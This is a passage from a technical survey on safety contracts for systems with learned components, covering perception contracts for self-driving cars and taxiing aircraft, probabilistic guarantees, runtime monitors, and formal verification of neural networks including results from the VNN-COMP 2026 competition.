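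The theorem has demanding conditions. The system must cope with every mixture of local interventions on any variable in the environment. A local intervention sets or transforms one variable without reference to the others. The system's decisions must not affect the environment in any way that changes the score, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not most of what robots do. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem has finely tuned exceptions of measure zero. The system is also given a description of the shift, which makes the result stronger because coping with unannounced shifts is harder. The theorem doesn't cover some shifts, including biased selection of cases and the addition of a new kind of variable, such as a pet in an office that has never had one.

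Here, a system has "learned" a causal model if its choices contain the same information as the model, even if it doesn't store a diagram or reason with one. The experiments confirmed the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. They check the mathematics but provide little evidence about large trained networks.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the condition that decisions do not affect the environment, so their result applies to a factory robot that moves through a room and handles tools. They also tested their algorithm with several agents in one environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) examines what a system needs to pursue new goals in the same environment, and finds that a system that optimises only its immediate result does not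 need a model of how the environment changes.

The theorem mainly limits what contracts can guarantee. Training data that leave the causal structure open can't give a developer a guarantee against every local shift. Richens and Everitt point out that an ordinary prediction task hides this kind of problem. The clinic's records show that sickness and coughs go together, but without further assumptions they don't show which causes the other, and a model would need that information to stay right after any change to either. Unlabelled data from the new environment can help, because an epidemic changes how many people cough, but the clinic's table showed that several explanations can still fit such data.

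A system that meets the theorem's conditions may still be unable to answer counterfactual queries about a single case. The reconstruction contains only what experiments could reveal, which may not determine whether a different choice would have prevented a particular failure, as with the robot's two controllers.

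## Contracts for systems with learned perception

The guarantees in the previous section apply to a trained model on its own. In a car or an aircraft, the model is one of several parts, and engineers can analyse most of the others with established methods. They can then work out how accurate the model has to be for the whole system to be safe. Often it doesn't have to be right about every image. To work this out, they need rules for combining the contracts of different parts.

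### Contracts as sets of behaviours

Hoare's and Meyer's contracts describe a program's variables before and after it runs. A brake controller keeps reading distances and sending commands for as long as the car moves, so it has no end point for such a contract to describe. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) instead built a theory of contracts on behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of every variable in the system, such as the visibility, the camera's estimate and the car's speed at each moment. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general version for manufacturers who assemble parts from many suppliers. It attributes a lot of costly rework between manufacturers and suppliers to conditions of use that nobody had fully written down.

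In this theory, a component M is the set of behaviours it allows. A contract is a pair of sets (A, G), where A holds the behaviours that meet the assumption and G those that meet the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if

M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. Every behaviour that the component allows must either meet the guarantee or break the assumption. The component's surroundings, its environment, must stay within A.

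A contract is consistent if some component can satisfy it, and compatible if some environment can meet its assumptions. Two contracts may each be compatible but incompatible when combined, for example if a camera needs daylight and a night-vision sensor in the same system needs darkness.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, that is, if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. This is Meyer's rule for replacing a routine. For the comparison to work, each guarantee must first be written in its full form, G ∪ ¬A, which doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. With guarantees in that form, the composition of two contracts has

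- the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂
- the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The environment has to meet both assumptions, except in behaviours that the components themselves rule out.

Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked the main theorems of a version of this theory with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. To combine two contracts for the same component, say one for accuracy and one for speed, an engineer takes the union of the assumptions and the intersection of the guarantees. The formula printed in the paper swaps the union and intersection, but the definition in the Coq code is right, which shows why such checks are useful.

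### A camera and a brake controller

Suppose a car has a camera module that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a controller that uses the estimate to brake.

```
camera
require   visibility is more than 100 metres
ensure    the estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance

brake controller
require   the estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance
ensure    the car stops before it reaches the obstacle
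```

The controller meets its contract by leaving a margin. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The distance estimate may be 2 metres too high, and if readings arrive ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between them. The controller therefore has to brake as soon as a reading is 29 metres or less. If the camera's estimate could be 5 metres too high, the controller would have to brake at 32 metres.

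There are eight combinations of visibility, accuracy and outcome:

| Visibility | Estimate | Car | Who broke a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 m | Within 2 m | Stops | Nobody |
| Over 100 m | Within 2 m | Hits the obstacle | Controller |
| Over 100 m | Off by more | Stops | Camera |
| Over 100 m | Off by more | Hits the obstacle | Camera |
| 100 m or less | Within 2 m | Stops | Nobody |
| 100 m or less | Within 2 m | Hits the obstacle | Controller |
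| 100 m or less | Off by more | Stops | Nobody |
| 100 m or less | Off by more | Hits the obstacle | Nobody |

If both parts keep their contracts, only the four "nobody" rows are possible. Only one of those has good visibility, and in that row the car stops. The two contracts therefore compose into the claim that the car stops before the obstacle whenever visibility is more than 100 metres. The estimate no longer appears in the "require" line, because the camera's guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption.

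In the last row, the car crashes in fog even though both suppliers delivered what they promised. Under Meyer's rule, whoever let the car drive in fog is at fault.

The manufacturer can later fit a camera that is accurate to 1 metre whenever visibility is above 50 metres. The controller does not need rechecking, because the new contract refines the old one. A camera that is equally accurate but needs 200 metres of visibility is not a safe replacement.

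Contracts need more care when they are circular, with each assuming what the other guarantees. Suppose hard braking tips the car forward and spoils the camera's view, so the camera's contract assumes smooth braking. The controller's contract guarantees smooth braking only if the estimates are accurate. A drive with harsh braking and wrong estimates then breaks neither contract, and the composition formula assumes that the environment will prevent it. Engineers can break the circle by ordering the guarantees in time. If the first reading is accurate, the braking is smooth until the second reading, which is then accurate too, and so on.

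### Why the requirement is about the car

A complete specification for the camera would have to define which pictures contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write that as a formula over pixels. It is easy to specify that the car must not hit anything, because this only requires the distance between the car and every other object to stay above zero. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements are about objects and their arrangement in space and time, not about pixels. Engineers therefore state the requirement for the car and work backwards to what the camera has to deliver.

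The camera's contract above compares an estimated distance with the true distance and doesn't mention pixels either. A simulator or a separate instrument can supply the true distance. A camera that mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost still meets the contract if its distance estimate is right. If the contract counts "no obstacle" as an infinite distance, a camera that misses the pedestrian altogether violates it.

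A drawback of this approach is that a car forbidden to hit anything has to brake for plastic bags. Making an exception for them would bring back the problem of defining what is in the picture.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois turned this idea into what they call perception contracts. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe the system in three parts. Let x be the true state, such as the car's position, and e the conditions, such as fog or low light. The perception module h produces an estimate h(x, e), the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and the physics f gives the next state:

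next x = f(x, g(h(x, e))).

Let R be a set of safe states that the car should never leave. A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: for every x in R and all the conditions e that the contract covers, the estimate h(x, e) is in M(x).
2. Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.

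If the car starts in R, conformance means the first estimate is in M(x), and correctness then keeps the car in R. The same argument applies at every later step. Correctness involves no images and no neural network, so engineers can prove it with ordinary methods.

For example, a car may have to stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. If the car is x metres to the right of the centre and its camera estimates this distance as y, the controller moves it left by y/2 at each step. The next position, x − y/2, is between −1 and 1 exactly when y is between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. At the centre, the estimate can be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand limit, where x = 1, any estimate from 0 to 4 is safe. An average error rate would miss this asymmetry: the camera can overstate the distance by 3 metres there, but understating it by more than 1 metre would make the controller steer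 the car beyond the 1-metre limit.

This calculation gives the largest errors that the requirement allows. The developer also runs the camera in a simulator, records its estimates alongside the true states, and finds a bound that covers the errors. If the recorded errors fit within the allowed ones, the bound is a contract. Otherwise, the developer has to improve the camera, make the controller tolerate larger errors, or narrow the conditions that the contract covers.

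For a vision-based lane-keeping system, the group divided the states into regions and fitted a simple linear bound on the perception estimates in each. A later version used decision trees. They used program analysis to prove that the car stays in its lane if the estimates stay within the bound. They tested whether the estimates do so on recorded data, because the network's output depends on the surroundings in too complicated a way for a proof. Miao and colleagues call guarantees that combine proof and testing in this way "semi-formal".

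In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a system that lands an aircraft on a runway by camera and another that flies a drone through a series of gates. Their algorithm refines the contract using both the recorded data and the requirement, and it finds the states and conditions in which the manoeuvre is safe. The engineer therefore gets the assumption from the analysis instead of guessing it beforehand. The analysis also found conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

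### Correcting perception during a drive

A perception contract maps the true state to the permitted estimates. While a car is driving, its controller has only the estimate, so it needs an *inverse* contract, which maps an estimate to the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) trained a model to bound the error for each perceived value, so that the controller could allow for it.

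Miao and colleagues extended this approach. For an estimate y, they find every state that could have produced it, keep only those in R, and have the controller act as though the riskiest of them were the true one. If a reading of 30 metres in fog could come from a true distance of 24 to 33 metres, the car drives as if the distance were 24. They proved that the car stays in R as long as the true state is always among those considered.

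The proof also requires that a command which is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for the distance to a car in front, but it fails for position in a lane if risk is the distance from the centre, as in their illustration. Suppose the car in the earlier example may be 1 metre to the right of the centre or 0.9 metres to the left. Moving half a metre to the left is safe in the first, riskier case, but takes the car out of the lane in the second. The risk measure they used in their experiments combines several distances, with weights they chose by trial.

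The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that follows another along a lane. Two standard networks, YOLO and LaneNet, supplied the estimates. Three tracks, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. The car drove safely in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and it crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%), and the corrected drives took on average only 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

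In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was at some point missing from the set the method considered. A neural network had learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, and on test data they contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one of the three controllers but only six with another, even though the networks and weather were the same.

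### From single frames to whole drives

The 91.2% figure applies to single frames, but the theorem applies only if every frame of a drive conforms. If the misses were random, 100 frames in a row would all conform about once in 10,000 attempts. The correction did much better than that, so the misses must have been clustered or often harmless.

Even if a much better perception module has a 99% chance of conforming on each frame and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 frames all conform is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 30 frames per second, 100 frames cover little more than three seconds of driving. If errors aren't independent, we can't calculate this chance from the per-frame figure alone. It could be as high as 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few 100-frame runs, or as low as zero, if every run contains exactly one.

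Errors usually come in clusters because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. For the same overall error rate, clustering makes error-free drives more common but the other drives more dangerous. Many controllers can recover from one bad reading, but not from fifty in a row, as can happen when the sun shines into the lens.

A developer could try to make the error rate per frame low enough that a whole drive is likely to be free of errors. At ten frames per second, an error rate of one in 3.6 million gives at least a 99% chance of an hour without errors, whether or not errors are independent. Showing this rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 11 million independent frames without an error, and frames from the same drive are not independent.

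The test frames also come from a particular mix of conditions, so a bound fitted to them depends on that mix. Conformal prediction can provide a bound that holds with a stated probability, but it assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the recorded ones. In the correction experiments, the data came from 20 kinds of simulated weather. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the factors that matter, and the contract does not cover any factor the experts leave out.

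### Contracts that hold with a probability

One way to avoid the problem with single frames is to write contracts about whole drives and estimate how often the contracts hold. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) do this in *ScenicProver* using traces, which are ordered records of what the system and its environment did in each run. They write assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A guarantee might be that whenever the measured distance is below a threshold, the next command is to brake fully. The user describes the environment in Scenic, a language that can generate random situations for a simulator.

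ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract:

- A proof that the contract holds on every trace, which a program called Lean checks.
- Simulated runs, from which it calculates a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. For example, 1,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 99.3% at 99.9% confidence.
- An assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification for a sensor.

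It then combines the evidence for separate contracts. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not their failures are independent. With 99% and 98%, this lower bound is 97%, because the probability that at least one contract fails is at most 1% + 2% = 3%.

Vin and colleagues assume that the pieces of evidence are independent and multiply their confidence levels, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8001%. They could have dropped the assumption with almost no loss of confidence, since adding the chances of error gives 99.8% however the pieces are related.

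The main example is an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both conditions hold, the radar and the laser are accurate, and so is the median, however wrong the camera is, because the median lies between the two accurate readings or equals one of them. Both conditions hold in 35% of the situations, where the median's accuracy therefore needs no testing, so the whole testing budget can go to the other 65%.

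After eight hours of simulation, this approach showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. It passed 91.55% after only 15 minutes. In another example, where a drone had to fly along a wall in wind, 53% of situations needed no simulation. The bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, which roughly halves the possible failure rate, as expected when about half the cases are already settled. The researchers wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes and Lean checked them.

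These examples show that the bookkeeping works, but they don't test it on learned perception, because the "camera" is just the true distance plus a little random noise, with no neural network. The bound for the car still allows about one failure in 18 runs, and it could not have exceeded 99%, because that was the level assumed for the brakes. The tested figures all describe the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

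### Bright and dark taxiways

A perception contract guarantees nothing about a system if the network occasionally violates the contract. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and calculates how likely the system is to fail given the errors the network makes. One of its two case studies uses TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways by camera. TaxiNet judged the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. An equal mixture of the two would give about 73%, which understates its accuracy in bright conditions and overstates it in dark ones.

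They therefore build a separate model for each condition. For every true state, they count how often the network gives each answer and turn the counts into probabilities. They then add the controller and the physics to get a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The method works for a network of any size because it doesn't analyse the network's internals.

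A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed time. Watson and colleagues summarise each scenario by where it leaves the aircraft and how likely it is to end in an error, and then join the summaries. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Scenario | Aircraft starts | Ends centred | Ends off-centre | Leaves the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Centred | 90% | 10% | 0% |
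| Bright | Off-centre | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Dark | Centred | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Dark | Off-centre | 30% | 40% | 30% |

An aircraft that starts in the centre and passes through a bright stretch and then a dark one leaves the taxiway with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 7.5%. If the dark stretch comes first, the probability is 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.05, or 6.75%.

The order of the scenarios is often unknown in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition that every scenario preserves. In the example, if an aircraft still on the taxiway has at most a 45% chance of being off-centre before a scenario, the same is true afterwards, whether the scenario is bright or dark. Each scenario then adds at most about 16 percentage points to the chance of an error, whatever the order. This bound is crude and reaches 100% after seven scenarios, so it is useful only if each scenario is very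 safe. Their second case study applies the method to a simulated race car with a laser scanner, with straights, left turns and right turns as the scenarios.

The Markov chain assumes that each frame is an independent draw from the dataset for that state and condition. If glare spoils fifty frames in a row, the model will underestimate how often long runs of errors occur. Using finer scenarios, including one for glare, would help, but someone has to think of each scenario and collect images for it.

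### Measuring whether the assumptions still hold

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody had studied how changes in the images affect perception contracts or probabilistic models like the Markov chain. Their method replaces single error rates with ranges wide enough to contain the true rates with a stated confidence. It then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run that any rates in those ranges allow, say 1%. Finally, it uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within the ranges.

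Suppose the original data put the rate of large errors between 2% and 6%, and 3 of the first 100 frames in a new town have large errors. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 72% probability that the true rate is in that range. With 12 large errors, the probability would be less than 1%. The guarantee is then that, with 72% probability, at least 99% of runs in the new town are safe. The 72% figure is pessimistic because half of the remaining 28% is the probability that the camera's rate of large errors there is below 2%.

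This is more informative than a guarantee that stops applying without warning. However, to count the errors, the developer must collect true states from the new environment before the system goes into use. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on Mountain Car with a camera. It reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones, but neither task closely resembles driving on a real road.

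A runtime monitor has to check the assumptions once the system is in use. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that measures taken before deployment are often not enough to certify systems that rely on learned perception, and that such systems need monitors while they run. Some assumptions, such as visibility above 100 metres, are far easier to monitor than others because a separate instrument can measure them. No instrument can measure whether today's pictures come from the same source as the training data.

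The system also needs a fallback for when the monitor detects that an assumption has failed. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the perception module output "unknown" instead of a doubtful estimate. A simpler, verified controller then takes over from the learned one, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture. The switch must happen early enough for the simple controller to keep the car safe. If the monitor takes a second to detect fog, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres on readings that may be wrong, so the safety margin must also cover that distance.

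Most contracts have several assumptions, each with its own monitor, and the system needs one overall level of confidence. In 2022 Ruchkin and colleagues proposed writing down how the guarantee depends on the assumptions and combining the monitors' probabilities accordingly. Suppose one monitor gives a 95% probability that visibility is good and another gives a 90% probability that the lens is clean. A guarantee that needs both conditions has them with probability 85.5% if they are independent, and at least 85% if they are not, so assuming independence makes little difference to the minimum in this example.

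Whether failures are independent matters much more for backups. Consider a car that is safe as long as either its laser or its camera works, where the laser works with probability 95% and the camera with probability 90%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. If whatever stops the laser, such as heavy rain, always stops the camera too, the chance is 5%, ten times as high. Software agents built on the same language model can also fail together.

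The monitors' probabilities also need testing. A monitor is calibrated if the assumption holds 90% of the time when it reports 90%, and likewise for other probabilities. Developers check this on past data, so a change in conditions can make the monitor wrong at the same time as the camera system, especially if both were trained on the same images. A separate visibility meter avoids that problem, but it measures only visibility, so it would report excellent conditions on a clear evening even though glare from the low sun over the runway could impair the camera system.

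## Proving that a neural network meets its contract

The evidence that a network meets its perception contract comes from tests. For smaller networks, programs called verifiers may find a proof if engineers can describe the inputs with inequalities.

### Every input in a set

A verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. It must either prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X or find a counterexample, an x in X whose output is outside Y. X is the assumption of the contract and Y is the guarantee.

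In the most common kind of problem, X is a ball around one input. Take a picture of a stop sign that the network labels correctly, and let every colour value in it change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The contract is that the label stays the same for every picture in this ball. A small picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with five options for each, the number of pictures in the ball has more than 2,100 digits, so nobody can test them all. (Whether designers care about exactly these changes is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

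The other standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft about possible collisions. An early prototype used 45 neural networks. Each takes five inputs, the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds, and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice. The advice with the lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote contracts for these networks, including this one:

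```
advise (distance, direction, heading, own speed, other speed)
require   the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away,
          almost straight ahead, and flying towards this one
          both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more,
          and this one at 980 or more
ensure    "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

This contract covers a whole region of situations but concerns only the network's scores. Avoiding a collision also depends on the pilot or autopilot and the physics, which need their own contracts.

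### Bounding the output

Most of these networks are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with two of them,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

for x between −1 and 1, with the contract that y is at most 1.5. This network computes the size of x without its sign, so y never exceeds 1 and the contract holds. A verifier has to establish this without recognising the formula.

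The method that needs the least computation works out a range for each unit separately. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too high to prove the contract. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two units as unrelated.

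One remedy is to split the inputs at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is below 0, the same bound holds with the units exchanged. The two cases cover every input, which proves the contract.

Another remedy, linear relaxation, bounds each unit with a straight line in x instead of a plain number. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

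ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The verifier adds the two upper bounds, x cancels, and the sum is exactly 1, which proves the contract without a split.

Relaxation is not always enough. Katz and colleagues use a small network that always outputs its own input, which one can build as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suppose the contract is that the output exceeds the input by no more than 0.3. The second unit has a minus sign, so the verifier needs a line below it, and ReLU(−x) ≥ −αx works for any slope α from 0 to 1. The output minus the input is then at most

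(x + 1)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x.

With α = 0, this bound reaches 1 at x = −1. The best slope, α = 1/2, lowers it to 1/2 everywhere, which is still more than 0.3 even though the true difference is zero. If the verifier splits at x = 0, both units become exact on each side and the bound drops to zero.

Leading verifiers combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole set of inputs. If the bound is good enough, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier splits the set, usually according to whether some unit is on or off, and bounds each part separately. It drops the parts it has proved safe and keeps splitting the others until none are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. The tool α,β-CROWN is named after two parts of this procedure, the search for the best slopes α and a technique, β, that makes the bounds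 account for the splits.

### Why some proofs take too long

A ReLU is undecided if its input can be positive for some x in the set and negative for others. Only undecided ReLUs need to be split into on and off cases, and n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A larger ball around a picture usually leaves more ReLUs undecided, so verifying the same network can be easy for tiny changes to the picture and infeasible for bigger ones.

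Katz and colleagues avoided most of the splits. Their program treats the network as a system of linear equations, temporarily lets some ReLUs take impossible values, and repairs those values one at a time. It splits on a unit only when repairs don't settle it, and many units don't affect the proof. This let them verify networks ten times as large as earlier tools could.

They also argued that the problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems include many kinds of logic puzzle and scheduling task. Nobody knows a method that solves any of them quickly in every case, and a quick method for one would solve them all. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, which requires forcing each input to be 0 or 1 although inputs can be any real number.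 The piece of network that was meant to do this let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. Apart from a shift, this is the two-unit network from the worked example.

Their repair also shows that the difficulty lies in working out which ReLUs are on. Once that is known, only linear inequalities remain, and computers solve those quickly. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can therefore be solved in reasonable time, however many inputs there are. Restricting the network's shape doesn't help. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with a single layer of ReLUs, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four units wide but many layers deep.

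These results are about the worst case. They don't rule out quick proofs for the networks people train, so researchers have to find the practical limits by experiment.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly contest between verifiers. The organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a contract and a time limit.

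α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, came first. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 there were thirteen, and a newcomer called Vibecheck took second place with 3,108 problems solved. Two of its developers at Stony Brook University had made it in two months by having Claude Code write the program. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

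The overall percentage is flattering because 1,080 of the problems involve tiny networks for classifying sentences. Without those, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. Its results on individual sets of problems are more informative:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
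| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu problems once took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them, often within a few seconds each. In 47 of the 186 cases, the tools find a counterexample, which means that the prototype network breaks its contract.

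The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a contract is to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its contracts allow a change to only a single pixel, which leaves most units decided. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied the sets of small and larger photographs, left out pictures whose contracts its simplest method could prove, so the tools would do better on an ordinary sample.

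Solving a verification problem often means finding a counterexample, which shows that the network violates its contract. In a set of problems about German traffic signs, the networks restrict most of their numbers to +1 and −1 to save memory. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 contracts in this set, and no tool proved any of the 45.

Some problem sets replace the ball with a set of inputs closer to real conditions. One uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, like the system in the previous section, and connects it to a second network that generates the images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The contract requires the steering command to stay close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60 problems,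 and 59 of the contracts hold.

With this arrangement, a verifier can prove something about images without anyone defining them pixel by pixel. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images with a low sun, the proof does not cover glare. No verifier can check whether the generator's images match the camera's.

### What has been proved about transformers

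Language models and many newer vision systems are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their attention mechanism multiplies computed values together and uses exponentials to turn scores into weights. A verifier needs a separate relaxation for each of these operations, and the errors accumulate.

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and label about 60% of small photographs correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow on purpose, and replaced a standard operation with one that is easier to verify. The contracts allow each colour value to change by one step out of 255. Even so, the best credible result was 61.5%.

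One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but there are reasons to doubt this result. The people who built the set had removed the pictures for which they found a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "the contract holds" would probably not be caught. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

The sentence classifiers use a language model, but the proofs about them don't cover it either. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small separate network decides from 30 numbers whether, for example, the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers collected rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The contract is that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It held in 418 cases and failed in 662. A failure does not prove that any real sentence fools the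 classifier, because most points in a box correspond to no sentence. A proof covers all the rewordings the designers collected, but a new rewording can fall outside the box.

In 2024 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead used an understanding of how a transformer works to shorten the proof. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, and sought to guarantee a minimum accuracy over all possible lists. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can prove the guarantee by running the model on every one. This is impossible for a real language model, since even 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be arranged in about 10⁴⁷⁰ ways.

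A shorter proof groups the lists. These transformers work by giving most of their attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. If the proof shows that the largest number always gets enough attention to outweigh the rest, it covers many lists at once. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and compared the accuracy each one guaranteed. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model and usually guaranteed lower accuracy. The main obstacle was the small errors that the explanation of the model did not account for. They looked like noise, and the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way.

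Later that year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to networks with one hidden layer, trained on a problem in abstract algebra. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress on a toy problem, but nobody has a comparable proof for a transformer of useful size.

### From the proof to the running system

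Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the next larger number that the format can store is 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long sums in whatever order is fastest, so two machines can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs.

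Rounding errors matter when an output is close to the limit. In 2021 Jia and Rinard showed how to systematically exploit rounding errors that a verifier ignores to find inputs that violate its guarantee. A margin between the proven bound and the contract's limit protects against this. If the verifier proves that y is at most 1 and the contract allows 1.5, a rounding error in the seventh digit is harmless. Verifiers can also include rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU.

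The competition had to decide what counts as a counterexample in such cases. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, one about the contract as written and the other about a slightly looser version. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of one program. If the output violated the contract only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues say this makes borderline cases reproducible, but their meaning still depends on the software.

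*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that a proof about the mathematical network cannot establish that the code is free of faults. It proposes verifying the program itself, including its rounding, and offers 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the verified code, so it does not cover a version that the developer later compresses to fit on a cheaper chip.

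Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times and NeuralSAT 94 times. Agate's developer attributes its failures largely to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made one mistake, on problems its own team had designed to catch faulty verifiers by hiding counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

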